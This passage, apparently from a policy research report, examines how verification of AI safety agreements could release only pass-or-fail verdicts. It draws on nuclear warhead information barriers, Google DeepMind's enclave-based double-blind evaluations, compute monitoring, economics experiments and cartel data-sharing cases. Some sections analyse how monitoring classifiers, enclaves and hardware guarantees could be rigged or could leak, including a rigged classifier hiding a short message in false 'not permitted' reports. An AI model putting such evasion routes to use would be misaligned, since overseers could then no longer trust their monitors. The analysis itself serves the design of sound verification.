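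Another combination would give the verdict to one recipient immediately and to everyone else later. Kinateder's example suggests that this could preserve most of the deterrence if the early recipient can punish a violator. One candidate for the early recipient is the administration's AI task force. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force would first need a way to punish a company that broke the accord.

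US competition agencies once encouraged competitors that shared data to combine an intermediary, delay and aggregation. WilmerHale's *Revisiting Information Sharing in the Wake of Agri Stats and RealPage* (2026) describes "safety zones" that the agencies created for healthcare in 1996 and later extended to other industries. Competitors could generally exchange prices or wages if a third party managed the exchange and the data were more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute, none could account for more than 25% of the data, and it had to be impossible to work out an individual company's figures. The agencies have since withdrawn this guidance.

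A three-month delay would have a fairly small effect in the worked example, raising the required discount factor from 0.50 to 0.71. The other conditions are harder to meet. Four developers are too few, and six would still fail the test for total computing power if one had more than a quarter of it. A verdict on a named developer would defeat the purpose of the aggregation rule, which was meant to stop competitors from policing each other, whereas a safety agreement depends on them doing so.

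### Which assumptions matter most

The comparison depends heavily on the rivals' prior. If rivals are 99% sure that a developer will pass, and think levels 1 to 6 equally likely if it does, the binary report leaks only 0.08 bits. The three bands still leak 1.07 bits, because they separate developers that comply from one another. That is 13 times as much as the binary report, instead of about twice as much. Joint verdicts lose much of their advantage, because a joint verdict on four such developers leaks 0.24 bits and four separate verdicts leak only 0.32. In an agreement that nearly everyone keeps, a developer therefore has more reason to resist bands than to ask for a joint verdict.

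The value of delay depends on how unpredictable progress is, not on how fast it is. If the developer moved up exactly one level every quarter, a rival could add four levels to what it learned from a year-old verdict, so the verdict would still leak the full 0.81 bits. If the level instead rose by zero or two each quarter with equal probability, average progress would be the same but the leak would fall to 0.31 bits.

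If a defector could gain a permanent lead within a quarter, even an immediate verdict would come too late, and the warning that bands provide might justify the extra information they leak.

The ranking also leaves out the earlier point, from Pearce and colleagues, that holding back unreliable verdicts and releasing them together can help cooperation. Delay may not help in practice, though. *Cooperative Institutions* (Evdokimov and Rahman, 2014) tested it in a laboratory game with imperfect monitoring, and subjects earned significantly more without the delay.

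## Engineering tests: devices and sealed evaluations that release only a result

Since the 1980s, arms-control engineers have worked on machines that examine a nuclear warhead and show only a pass or a fail. Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors can check by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. A future treaty might also cover warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement. Inspectors would then need to know whether a sealed container holds a real warhead or a fake. Radiation measurements can help them tell, but they also reveal the warhead's secret design.

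### Red and green lights

*The Attribute Measurement Technique*, by MacArthur, Langner and colleagues, describes the usual solution, an information barrier. This combination of hardware, software and procedures keeps the warhead, the detectors and the secret readings on one side and lets only an agreed, limited result through to the inspectors. It has several layers so that no single fault releases a secret.

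In the attribute method, the two countries first agree on a few properties, or attributes, that a real warhead should have. A computer behind the barrier compares each secret reading with a threshold that isn't secret. It turns on a green light if the object has the attribute and a red light if it doesn't. A Russian nuclear institute in Sarov built such a machine, the AVNG, and demonstrated it to a joint American and Russian audience in June 2009. The AVNG checks whether plutonium is present, whether there is more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material.

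MacArthur and colleagues admit that the lights do little to convince inspectors that the machine works, because a display simple enough to protect secrets shows too little to confirm it. They suggest adding an open mode, in which inspectors may open the doors and look at the full readings while the machine holds a specially marked container reserved for objects that aren't secret. The detectors must receive no signal about which mode the machine is in, or a dishonest host (the country that owns the warhead) could rig them to work properly only in the open mode. The two countries can also design the machine together and each build a copy.

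AI evaluators could borrow the open mode by running their checks on a model that anyone can download and showing every score to the other developers. They could then run the same checks on a secret model and publish only the verdict. The other developers would have more reason to trust that verdict, but they would also know more precisely what sort of model passes, so a pass would reveal more to them about the secret model.

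### Attributes and templates

Inspectors who see a green light for "more than 2 kilograms" learn a lower bound on the plutonium in the warhead, just as rivals learn an upper bound on a model's capability when it passes a check with a ceiling. Philippe, Glaser and colleagues criticize this way of checking warheads, the attribute method, in *Resolving the Information Barrier Dilemma*, a paper in the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management workshop proceedings *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014). They argue that the method inherently reveals design information, and that a short, fixed list of attributes may make cheating easier.

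A low threshold leaks less, like a lax capability ceiling, but a fake with 2.1 kilograms of plutonium would also get a green light.

The alternative is the template method, in which the machine records a detailed radiation fingerprint of a reference warhead and compares every other warhead with it. Inspectors learn only whether each one matches. According to Philippe and colleagues, specialists generally consider this the more robust approach. But a match proves only that two objects are alike, so inspectors need some other reason to believe that the reference is a real warhead, such as having picked it at random from missiles on duty.

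AI has a close counterpart to the template method. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a workshop about verifying AI development, describes work on proving which version of a model is running, so that an auditor could tell whether users are getting the version that outside evaluators tested. A match reveals nothing about how strong the model is, but a mismatch shows that the developer has changed the model since the test, which may alert rivals to an unannounced update.

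### How much a one-word display leaked in the Sandia study

*Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance* (Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, Sandia National Laboratories, United States, 2020) calculates how much an information barrier leaks when it can show only "Valid" or "Invalid". In its example, a genuine object contains caesium-137 and a second radioactive isotope, either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88. Inspectors should learn whether the object is genuine but not which second isotope it contains. Because there are only two possibilities, the second isotope's identity carries at most 1 bit of information.

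A detector counts gamma rays in one band of energies. The container can hold any of six things, and all except the empty container have the same amount of caesium:

| Contents | Second isotope, in microcuries | Average counts per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 5 |
| Genuine object | Cobalt-60, 9.3 | 1,510 |
| Genuine object | Yttrium-88, 10.0 | 1,450 |
| Decoy | None | 1,020 |
| Decoy | Cobalt-60, 14.7 | 1,750 |
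| Decoy | Yttrium-88, 12.8 | 1,700 |

Design A shows "Valid" if the count falls within n standard deviations (about 38 counts each) of the average for the two genuine objects, which is about 1,480. Design B has two ranges, one centred on the count for each genuine object, and shows "Valid" if the count falls within either.

The leak is the mutual information between the display and the second isotope, which depends on what the inspectors believed beforehand. The host can't know that, so Reinhardt and colleagues searched for the prior beliefs that maximise the leak. They decided against assuming that the inspectors think all the contents equally likely. They think the two countries should work out the figure together, and that both can agree that minimising the worst case is a reasonable goal.

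Design A leaked nearly 0.8 bits with a wide range and n ≈ 3.75, but very little with n below 1. Design B leaked a lot at every setting, and at some settings it also conveyed more than 0.6 bits about whether the object was genuine.

How much the display reveals about the isotope depends on what inspectors already know. Inspectors who are sure that the object is genuine learn almost nothing from design A, because the two genuine objects produce "Valid" about equally often. But if inspectors have intelligence that the container holds either a genuine object with yttrium or a decoy with cobalt, "Valid" means yttrium and "Invalid" means cobalt. The better the barrier separates genuine objects from decoys, the more these inspectors learn about the isotope.

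This also explains why a narrow range leaks less. Based on the count rates in the table, design A with n = 1 rejects about 45% of genuine objects, so an "Invalid" result is weak evidence. This protects the secret in the same way as an intermediary that is often wrong. When the ranges are narrow, design B accepts more genuine objects than design A (about half versus fewer than 30% at n = 0.5), so inspectors with that kind of intelligence learn more from design B.

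Based on the same count rates, the worst-case leak appears to be larger than the published figures. If the inspectors consider the genuine object with yttrium and the decoy with cobalt equally likely, design A leaks about 0.98 bits at n = 3.75 and 0.35 bits at n = 1. The search over priors may therefore have missed the most damaging ones.

Reinhardt and colleagues warn against generalising from their results. The recommended range depends heavily on the detector, the genuine objects and the possible decoys. They also simulated the radiation on a computer, and they describe the data as notional in their slides.

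Still, an indirect leak like the one that reveals the isotope could matter for AI. Suppose a rival has heard that a developer is training either an ordinary model within the agreed computing limit or a new type of model that exceeds it. If the developer then passes a check on computing power, the rival can infer that the model is the ordinary type, even though the inspector never looked at the design.

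### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

Philippe and colleagues wanted to get rid of the information barrier, partly because neither country can fully trust its electronics. The host could hide a circuit that turns the light green for a fake, and the device might leak secret readings through a channel the host doesn't know about. Inspectors could pick one circuit out of ten at random to use and take the others apart, but as of 2014 this would not reveal some kinds of tampering with the transistors. The host generally won't let inspectors examine the device again once it has measured a secret object. A joint British and Norwegian project had shown that strong barriers are possible, but Philippe and colleagues doubted that any barrier would satisfy a truly sceptical country.

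Their alternative, which Glaser, Barak and Goldston had proposed, is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof. They explain it with marbles. Alice has two cups and wants to prove to Bob that both contain the same number of marbles, between 1 and 100, without revealing the number. She prepares two buckets, each of which should contain 100 minus that number. Bob chooses which cup to pour into which bucket and then counts the marbles. If Alice is honest, he finds 100 in each bucket, whatever the number is. If the cups differ, Alice can prepare a matching bucket for each, but there is a 50% chance that Bob will pour each cup into the wrong bucket and find the wrong totals. After five rounds, she has only a 3% chance of cheating undetected.

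For warheads, the two cups become the reference warhead and the one under inspection, and neutrons take the place of marbles:

1. The host secretly preloads two sets of detectors with neutron counts that form the negative of the image it expects.
2. The inspectors choose which set to use with which warhead.
3. A generator fires neutrons through each warhead at the detectors.
4. The inspectors check that the final counts are uniform.

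If the warheads match, the image and its negative add up to the same agreed number everywhere. The detectors contain a gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so they need no electronics. Random variation in the counts could reveal information about the warhead, so the host makes the preloaded counts random as well. Both sets of counts follow a Poisson distribution, so their sum does too, and each final count has the same average and spread however much of it came from the warhead. The detectors therefore hold no secrets afterwards, so inspectors can examine them freely.

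This protection applies only to a pass. If the warheads differ, or if the host mixes up the detectors, the image and its negative don't cancel and part of a secret picture may remain. Philippe and colleagues see this as another reason for the host not to cheat. But they recognise that an honest mistake could also expose the design, and suggest adding a fail-safe. An AI agreement could create the same problem if a fail automatically led to the release of scores or transcripts. Letting the developer ask for a private retest first would protect it against mistakes, but would also give a guilty developer more time.

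The results in the 2014 paper come from simulations with an array of 367 detectors. A target of 1,000 counts per detector was enough to reveal when a large amount of material had been removed or replaced, such as when lead was substituted for tungsten. The researchers were still designing the physical experiment.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluations

In an AI evaluation, the developer wants to protect its model, and the evaluator wants to protect its test questions, because a model that has trained on them will get inflated scores. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had tried a method that protects both. Outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with questions that Google couldn't see.

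The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. Trask, Messing and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that the chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It also signs a digital fingerprint of the running software with a key derived from secrets the manufacturer built into the chip. Both sides check the fingerprint before sending in their data.

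Each side can also black out parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. The enclave runs the code only after both sides have approved it. They also choose in advance whether one or both of them will receive the result.

AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, ran one of the evaluations. It used reserve questions, which no model had ever processed, from AILuminate, a benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered topics such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore.

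The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Google couldn't see the questions or the model's answers, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that developed the software for the exchange.

The enclave released much more than a verdict. A diagram in *Double Blind Evals* shows the evaluator receiving summary scores, but in the evaluation that AVERI ran, AVERI decrypted the answers and its staff graded them. Trask and colleagues publish neither scores nor a pass-or-fail result. AVERI could have acted as an intermediary, seeing the details and giving other developers only a one-word verdict, but no other developer was due to receive one. Anyone could already use Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so a verdict on it would probably have revealed little anyway.

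In the pilot, both sides entrusted real secrets to the enclave. An earlier trial in 2024, by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, had used only an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a biology dataset. The pilot is good evidence that the organisations involved find the method acceptable, but weaker evidence that it would withstand an attack.

Trask and colleagues report several gaps in the protection. Some of Google's proprietary code could not be inspected or checked against the approved functions, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also can't reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services helped verify the software fingerprint. The basic guarantee assumes that the computer's owner and the chip's manufacturer won't collude. In the pilot, Google's cloud business owned the computer, so AVERI was keeping its questions from the same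 company that ran the machine.

Scale is another obstacle. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. According to the report on the AViD workshop, current enclaves are generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes, and give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than the computing did. If every sealed evaluation needs this much preparation, more people will know about it in advance, and its timing may leak before there is a result.

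### Designs that would release less

An enclave can also release only a verdict. Trask and colleagues give the classic example of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both send their balances to an enclave, which outputs who has more and then deletes everything. Two AI developers that compared their capability levels this way would each learn whether they were ahead, and in some race models that knowledge makes a disaster more likely.

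*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware for AI chips that would assure each side that the other learns only the final result of an evaluation. The hardware could also verify that the evaluators are testing the right model, which an enclave doesn't do by itself. It could prove that the developer ran automated tests at regular intervals during training, but a verdict after every test would show roughly when the model crossed a limit.

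Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think engineers could design and test one version of this hardware in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They point out that a secure device solves only part of the problem, because evaluations are still at an early stage and may not measure the property the agreement is about.

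Scher and Thiergart also discuss classifiers that would monitor what AI systems are doing, similar to the filters companies use to catch harmful requests. Suppose such a classifier examines all the work in a data centre but can send out only "permitted" or "not permitted", once an hour. That amounts to 8,760 bits a year. At this rate, copying a model with one terabyte of weights would take about 900 million years, so a rival couldn't use a rigged classifier to steal it.

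But 8,760 bits is also enough for about 1,100 characters of text, which could describe a developer's most important research idea. Sending that much text would require thousands of false reports of "not permitted", which someone would surely notice. If the developers investigate after ten such reports, the hidden message can have at most about 109 bits, or 14 characters, which could still be a code name or a release date. Limiting the number of fails therefore protects against a dishonest device as well as against rivals that keep asking questions.

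Other designs limit what inspectors measure. Scher and Thiergart consider it especially promising to restrict the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The outside connection would be fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for many groups to train a large model together. Inspectors could check these connections without seeing any code, and would learn how the data centre is laid out but not what the developer does with it.

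Sensors that record a data centre's power use are another option. Their readings are noisy and coarse, which *AViD Workshop 2026* presents as an advantage when developers worry about leaking commercial information. But even a coarse sensor would reveal the date of a training run if it can distinguish training from answering users' questions.

### Measuring what rivals can infer

Google's pilot tested whether two organisations could keep their inputs secret from each other, but not what a competitor could infer from the result. The Sandia study examined such inference, though for imaginary objects.

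The Sandia method could be applied to AI without exposing anyone's secrets. It requires the probability of each verdict for each type of object, which Reinhardt and colleagues suggest estimating with test objects that aren't sensitive. For AI, these could be models that anyone can download. Evaluators could run a capability check on many of them, record how often models at each level pass, and calculate the leak for the prior that makes it largest. On the eight-level scale with a ceiling at level 6, a verdict that is always right leaks at most 1 bit, compared with 0.81 bits if the rival considers all levels equally likely. If the verdict is wrong 10% of the time, these figures fall to 0.53 and 0.41 bits.

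That calculation would include only the connections its designers thought of. A real competitor would combine the verdict with its date, the choice of tests and whatever it already knew about the company. To see how much this adds, researchers could give two groups of industry analysts the same public information about a developer, show only one group the verdict, and ask both to estimate the strength of the developer's best model and the date of its next release. If the group with the verdict came closer, the difference in accuracy would directly measure how much the verdict had revealed.

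## Laboratory experiments on monitoring and cooperation

Economists have long run simpler experiments in which students play a game for money and the researchers vary what the players learn about each other. Most use the repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability, usually about 90%, which serves as the discount factor. When the game ends, the computer pairs each player with someone new.

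In the three main experiments on noise, a game lasted about eight to ten rounds on average, and players took home between $14 and $48. An AI company has far more at stake, and it can't start again with a new competitor within minutes of a loss, as the players could. The players also had no secrets to protect, because they all knew the payoffs and a signal could reveal only what the other player had done. These experiments can therefore show how well an unreliable report deters cheating, but not what happens when the report also reveals how strong a rival is.

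### Unreliable signals

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, studied 240 students at Ohio State University. Two players earned 25 points each if both cooperated and 16 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 28 and the other earned 15. In most treatments, players couldn't see each other's choices, but both saw the same number. It averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had defected, with random noise added.

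This number is a kind of graded report. The table shows how much of the benefit of cooperation the students achieved, from 0% if both players always defect to 100% if both always cooperate. To express the noise in terms of a binary report, the second column shows how often a cooperating player would misjudge the other by treating any number above 19 as a pass and any lower number as a fail.

| Noise | Wrong verdicts with a cutoff of 19 | Best result in theory | What the students achieved |
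|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 85% |
| Low | 18% | 95% | 77% |
| Medium | 39% | 49% | 70% |
| High | 45% | 0% | 47% |
| No signal at all | 50% (a coin toss) | 0% | 27% |

Students cooperated less when their signals were noisier, as the theory predicts. All groups started at almost the same level of cooperation. As the session went on, students with reliable signals learned to cooperate more, while those with very noisy signals or none learned to cooperate less.

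The students did worse than the theoretical best when the signal was good and better than it when the signal was bad. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that mistakes could explain both results. A mistaken defection sets off retaliation when players are mostly cooperating, while any mistake by players who should always defect is an act of cooperation.

It would be risky to conclude that AI developers could tolerate a verdict that is wrong 39% of the time. In another treatment, students met a new partner every round, so nobody could retaliate, yet they still cooperated 42% of the time, which is not significantly different from the result with high noise. Much of the cooperation under noisy signals may therefore reflect a general willingness to be nice to strangers, which companies may not share. Defection also wasn't very tempting, because it gained a player only 3 points, while mutual cooperation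 was worth 9 points more than mutual defection. In the earlier example with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, the two amounts are equal.

Most students ignored much of the detail in the signal. In all but the medium-noise treatment, the simplest rule that fitted their behaviour was to cooperate if the latest number was above some cutoff and defect otherwise, which reduced a graded signal to a binary one. But students used different cutoffs, and the differences grew with the noise, so one player might retaliate against a number that another would have accepted. An intermediary that announces a pass or fail would at least give everyone the same cutoff.

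Noise can also make people react less to bad news. In an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama, each player received a private signal about the other. Players cooperated more often after a good signal than after a bad one, and this difference was larger when the signals were more accurate. Noise that an intermediary adds to protect secrets may therefore weaken the response to a real breach.

### Giving the benefit of the doubt

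The closest match to an unreliable compliance verdict is a game in which the signal has only two values. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, ran one with 206 students at New York University. Some students saw the other player's actual choice. The rest saw signals that were wrong 10% of the time, either the signals about both players (the public version) or only the signal about the other player (the private version).

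In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber recruited 384 students at Harvard and put the errors in the players' actions. In most treatments, the computer occasionally reversed a player's choice. The other player saw the resulting move but didn't know whether it was an accident. A developer that exceeds a training limit by mistake and receives a correct fail would be in a similar position to the player whose choice was reversed. The table includes only the treatments in which cooperating gave the other player four times what it cost.

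| Experiment | What could go wrong | Cooperative choices | Kept cooperating after a bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyagi and colleagues | Nothing | 46% | 41% |
| Aoyagi and colleagues | Public signals wrong 10% of the time | 58% | 55% |
| Aoyagi and colleagues | Private signals wrong 10% of the time | 46% | 47% |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Nothing | 78% | 42% |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Accident in 1 choice out of 16 | 82% | 77% |
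| Fudenberg and colleagues | Accident in 1 choice out of 8 | 59% | 66% |

(The last column differs slightly between the experiments. Fudenberg and colleagues counted only a first defection after unbroken cooperation, while Aoyagi and colleagues counted any bad signal that followed a cooperative choice.)

If players in the public version had responded to the first bad signal by defecting for good, they would have kept only 37% of the benefit of cooperation, even if nobody had cheated first. The students were more lenient. Aoyagi and colleagues estimate that about half of those with unreliable signals used strategies that tolerate a single bad signal, compared with a third of those with accurate signals. Some kept a tally of good and bad signals. In the published version, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the damage from noise.

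Public errors even seemed to increase cooperation, from 46% to 58%. The difference is statistically significant, but it doesn't justify adding errors on purpose. Aoyagi and Fréchette found that a little noise reduced cooperation. In the Harvard experiment, accidents in 1 of 16 choices made no significant difference, and accidents in 1 of 8 reduced cooperation substantially.

Many of the Harvard students said that they had treated a first defection as an accident. Players who had begun to retaliate were also more likely to return to cooperation when accidents were possible. They did so 47% of the time when accidents were rare and 32% when they were common, compared with 19% when there were none. With accidents in 1 choice out of 8, players cooperated 59% of the time when cooperating gave the other player four times what it cost, but only 32% when it gave one and a half times the cost. A replication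 of the study succeeded in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

These results are fairly encouraging for binary reports. In theory, the worst outcome is that a single false fail destroys an agreement, but people seem to avoid this without much help if they know that errors happen. Developers would need to know the intermediary's approximate error rate, so the intermediary should publish it.

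But leniency also lets some cheating go unpunished. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that a strategy of retaliating only after two defections in a row loses out to a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating. They found no significant share of students alternating this way, but some said they had cooperated at first and then defected, hoping the other player would think the defections were accidents. A company with months to study the rules is probably more likely to find the loophole than students in a 90-minute session. A rule that forgives isolated fails should therefore count them over a long period, as the students who kept a tally did.

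The New York experiment also bears on whether an intermediary should announce verdicts to all the developers or write to each one privately. Cooperation was higher with public signals (58%) than with private ones (46%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The two players also made the same choice more often with public signals (71% of rounds, against 66%), and that difference was statistically significant. A player who sees a false fail against itself knows why the other might retaliate, but with private signals it doesn't see the fail, so the retaliation looks like an unprovoked defection.

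### Individual figures or averages

Market experiments are closer to the problem of leaks, because players can learn from each other's figures as well as check them. In these games, cooperation means restricting output to keep prices high. That is bad for customers, but the firms are tempted to exceed their agreed limit, as AI developers with such an agreement would be.

In *Does information about competitors’ actions increase or decrease competition*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000) had 96 students in Berlin play as firms in four-firm markets for 40 periods. In half the markets, each player learned only the average output or price of the other three firms. In the rest, players also learned each competitor's individual output or price and its profit.

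Firms competed harder when they saw individual figures instead of only averages. In the markets where firms chose how much to produce, average output in the last 20 periods was 74.7 units per firm with averages only and 83.4 with individual figures, and the corresponding prices were 76 and 52. Full cooperation would have meant 49.7 units per firm, and a standard model of selfish firms predicts 74.5. In markets where firms set prices, individual figures made no significant difference.

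Huck and colleagues explain the higher output by imitation. As long as the price is above cost, the firm that produces the most earns the most. The others see this and copy it, which drives the price down. When players saw individual figures, just over half of their output choices were within 10% of what the most profitable firm had produced in the previous period. Huck and colleagues also show that firms would reach the same outcome if each cared only about doing better than its competitors. This motive may describe AI developers in a race better than it describes ordinary companies.

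This result is the closest any of these experiments comes to a harmful leak. A graded report showing that the most successful developer also trains the largest models might encourage others to train larger ones, even if everyone is within the limit. A binary report would not show them which developer to copy. Leaving the measure of success out of a graded report might also help. Huck and colleagues mention an experiment by Offerman and others in which competition was slightly weaker when firms could see each other's output but not each other's profits.

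The result reverses when firms can talk. Gomez-Martinez, Onderstal and Sonnemans (2016), in *Firm-specific information and explicit collusion in experimental oligopolies*, found that individual data made markets very competitive when participants couldn't communicate, but made markets less competitive and cartels more stable when they could. According to the study's data record, communication also raised profits more when participants had individual data.

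A likely reason is that the players in Berlin had made no promises, so they had no compliance to check and could use the figures only to learn which choices were profitable. Firms that have agreed on a quota can use the same figures to see who exceeded it. AI developers with a written agreement are closer to these firms, which supports reporting on named developers rather than publishing industry totals. The support for publishing scores is weaker, because a named pass or fail also identifies a violator and gives the other developers much less to copy.

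In the experiment in *Endogenous information disclosure in experimental oligopolies* (Kopányi and Kopányi-Peuker, 2015), players could choose whether to share information. They used sharing to show that they wanted to cooperate, and they produced less when they shared. Those who chose not to share produced more than players who had no option to share, so a competitor who took a refusal to share as a bad sign would have been right on average. Whether players shared individual figures or totals made no significant difference to market outcomes, although individual figures led to more attempts to cooperate.

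### Late information

Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, tested whether players do better when they receive several unreliable signals together. Pairs of students at Tilburg University chose to produce three or four units and saw only a noisy market price. Depending on the treatment, they could change their output every period, every second period or every third, and they saw the prices for each block of periods together. The researchers chose the payoffs so that, in theory, players could sustain cooperation only with blocks of two, because blocks of one would cause too many false alarms and blocks of three would make defection too profitable.

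Players who couldn't talk cooperated in 28%, 24% and 23% of cases as the blocks got longer, and the differences were not significant. When players could chat at the start of each game, they cooperated much more often in every treatment, and most often with blocks of two. The predicted effect exists, but Bigoni and colleagues found that it mattered much less than communication.

The test also favored bundled reports more than real conditions would, because subjects could not change their output within a block, whereas a developer waiting for a late verdict can start a secret training run at any time. In the laboratory game by Evdokimov and Rahman, subjects earned more without a delay.

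In an older experiment, by Cason and Khan in 1999, players contributed to a shared fund, and the experiment varied only how soon they saw each other's past contributions, which were always reported accurately. According to Aoyagi and Fréchette's summary, the delay made no significant difference to contributions. This is weak evidence that delay is harmless, because the game had a fixed end, which undermines the threat of future retaliation. Aoyagi and Fréchette note that Cason and Khan don't specify what the players knew about the game's length.

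Late corrections may be useful even if late verdicts are not. In a 2002 experiment by Feinberg and Snyder, which Aoyagi and Fréchette also describe, players occasionally saw false figures for their own earnings. They cooperated more when they were told afterwards which figures had been false. This fits the idea of publishing a binary verdict immediately and the details later.

How quickly players can respond seems to matter most when they can see everything. Bigoni and colleagues report that Friedman and Oprea (2012) varied how often players in a prisoner's dilemma could change their choices. The median cooperation rate was as high as 90% when players could do so almost continuously, but cooperation was close to zero when they could change only once.

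In nearly all of these games, a player who has been cheated can retaliate as long as the game continues, and no player can gain a lasting lead. If a secret training run could produce such a lead, AI developers would be more like the players who could change their choice only once.

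## Observation: cartels and bank supervisors that limited what others could see

Companies in a price-fixing cartel have much the same problem as AI developers with a safety agreement. They are competitors who have promised to hold back, and each would gain by secretly breaking the promise. No court will enforce the deal, so they have to check on each other. Several cartels monitored their members with less information than they could have had, and investigators later published the details. These records cover only cartels that got caught, and much of the detail comes from companies facing fines, which had reason to play down what they did.

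### Sharing only the total

The cartel in isostatic graphite, a material used in making electrodes and semiconductors, held local meetings in several countries. According to the European Commission's 2002 decision against it, five or six companies usually attended the Italian meetings, where they commonly passed around a calculator and each typed in its own sales. Everyone saw the total for the Italian market but not the individual figures, so each company could work out only its own market share.

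This resembles the method of adding secret numbers that Lindell and Pinkas describe, but without the random number at the start. The second person could presumably read the first company's sales unless the first person cleared or hid the display. Anyone could also have typed in a false number.

Other cartels used an intermediary. From late 1996, four producers of plasterboard sent their German sales figures to an independent consultant every quarter, according to the European Commission's decision. The consultant added them up and sent back only the total. A cartel in low-density polyethylene, a common plastic, used a consulting firm in the same way.

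The copper plumbing tube cartel's reports became less detailed as its methods improved. The cartel ran from 1988 to 2001, and its five to nine members held about 65–80% of a European market worth roughly €1 billion. Sugaya and Wolitzky recount that each producer at first gave its sales in each country to one person, who compiled a spreadsheet. The producers later reported to a trade association, and finally to the World Bureau of Metal Statistics, which published only totals.

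The copper producers had other ways to catch cheats. They had agreed to protect each other's home markets, and each national market had a leader that set prices and watched for violations. Until at least 1995, tubes also needed a separate certification label for each country, which made foreign tubes easier to spot. Members could do without each other's sales figures partly because they could notice foreign tubes being sold in their home markets. AI developers would need an inspector to tell them when another developer had broken an agreement.

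### How strong the evidence is

Sugaya and Wolitzky see these cases as support for their theory that a cartel dividing up a market can benefit from keeping its members' data private, though they are careful about how much the cases prove. Of the four cartels that relied heavily on totals, three also protected home markets or allocated customers, compared with ten of the 20 others in the same survey. If the two practices were unrelated, at least three of the four would still combine them about 36% of the time.

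The figures for intermediaries are no stronger. Seven of the 12 cartels that allocated customers or territories used an outside facilitator, but so did four of the seven that allocated only market shares. Sugaya and Wolitzky call the statistical evidence weak, note that none of the relationships is statistically significant, and say the classifications behind them are highly subjective.

The Commission's decisions also show that cartel members usually saw more than totals. At the same Italian meetings where they passed around the calculator, the graphite companies told each other the prices they had quoted to each customer. A list of market shares was distributed at one meeting in July 1995, and at another that month the companies froze their shares of sales to 16 major customers. At international meetings, they reviewed each company's shipments.

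In the plasterboard case, three of the four producers had been exchanging their individual sales figures directly since 1992 and continued after hiring the consultant. The Commission concluded that the consultant's totals served to make the direct exchange more accurate. A producer that gave its rivals a false figure would have had to give the consultant the same one, or the numbers wouldn't add up.

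Legal caution may also have played a part. Sugaya and Wolitzky doubt this, since the cartels were plainly illegal anyway. But the plasterboard producers all stressed to the Commission that the consultant's system was lawful in itself. When one producer left the system in 1998, another sent over its lawyers' advice that the statistics posed no problem.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also mention that companies may be more willing to hand over their figures if competitors will see only the total, an explanation closer to the concerns of AI developers. They consider this plausible, but prefer their own theory because it would apply even if the cartel could audit its members' books. Either explanation would be a reason to limit what rivals see under an AI agreement. The cases show that competitors sometimes accept seeing only totals, but not that this makes an agreement last longer.

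### False figures and unwelcome true ones

In the mid-1980s, the German plasterboard producers had tried an even more private system. A consultancy collected everyone's sales and told each producer only its own market share. This gave producers a reason to under-report their sales. A company that sells 25 million square metres in a market of 230 million has a share of 11%. If the others hide 30 million square metres, its share appears to be 12.5%. If its quota is 12%, it will think it has sold too much and cut back.

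Gyproc, one of the producers, told the Commission that a manager eventually noticed competitors were underreporting, and that the company then no longer felt bound by the agreement. An internal memo suggests that it was still nominally in force in 1988.

The distrust lasted for years. In the 1990s, a senior executive at the British producer BPB opposed using a third party for data on the UK market because he suspected its competitor Knauf of having supplied false figures to the German system. When the companies reported directly to each other instead, BPB's representative in Britain initially gave competitors inaccurate figures, then corrected them gradually so that they wouldn't notice. Another BPB executive, who had told him to correct the numbers, was meanwhile giving the same competitors false figures for France and Germany.

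The graphite companies had similar trouble. At a meeting in May 1997, competitors pressed Ibiden to reveal its prices. An Ibiden employee later suggested, in a note on the minutes, that the company report prices higher than its real ones. He assumed the other companies were doing the same. That September, Toyo Tanso revised all its past shipment figures upward, explaining that it had been weighing blocks after trimming, and the other companies felt misled.

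An intermediary that relies on what AI developers choose to report would have the same weakness. Some cartels checked their members' reports. Awaya and Krishna note that a Swiss firm audited sales figures for the cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive, and that the cartel in sorbates, a group of food preservatives, compared reported sales with export statistics. For AI developers, the equivalent would be evaluators with direct access to models and computing records.

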